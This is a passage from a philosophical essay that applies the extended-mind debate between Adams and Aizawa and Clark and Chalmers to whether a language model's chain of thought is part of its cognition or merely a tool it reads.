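Adams and Aizawa think that arguments of this kind confuse what a process is connected to with what it consists of. The metal strip in a thermostat expands and contracts with the temperature of the room, but the expansion happens only in the strip. Their paper *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* makes the same point with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*. One possible answer to the joke is that no single neuron thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 either, and neurons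 are certainly part of something that does. But this shows only that the pencil could be part of a thinker, and Adams and Aizawa are right that needing the pencil doesn't make it part of one.

Adams and Aizawa accept Clark and Chalmers's principle, which they read as saying that the skull isn't a significant boundary in itself. For them, whether a process is cognitive depends on the nature of the process. One of their conditions is that cognition must involve content that doesn't come from convention. The numeral 5 stands for a number because people agreed that it should, but a person's thought about the number 5 doesn't need such an agreement to be about that number. The digits in a model's chain of thought also get their usual meaning from convention, so under this condition they could be part of cognition only if the process also involved states whose content doesn't. In a language model,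 the obvious place to look for such states is in the activations.

Comparing the chain to paper is misleading in one way. The benefits that Adams and Aizawa list all spare the person's memory or attention. Someone following the cups could manage without paper if the shuffles came slowly enough, because she can hold five digits in mind and apply the next shuffle to them. In an ordinary transformer, only the written line can bring a finished result back to the bottom layer. The chain therefore does for the model much of what memory does for the person, so taking it away is more drastic than taking away her paper.

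This gives Clark and Chalmers's principle more force when applied to a model's chain than to a sheet of paper. Clark has also proposed three rough conditions, set out by Adams and Aizawa, for an outside resource to count as part of someone's mind. The resource must be reliably available, the person must more or less automatically accept what it contains, and the information must be easy to access. A model's chain seems to meet these conditions about as well as Otto's notebook does. It is available to every later pass, and when Lanham and colleagues altered a figure in a chain, their model used the altered figure in its later calculations. Adams and Aizawa object that by such standards a rock could be part of someone's memory if she always had it with her and trusted it. This objection seems unfair to Clark, since two of his conditions concern information that the resource holds.

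If the chain is part of the thinker, the written lines could themselves be the model's premises. If it is only a tool, the model is more like a person reading her own notes, and its premises would be the states that reading the lines produces in the network.
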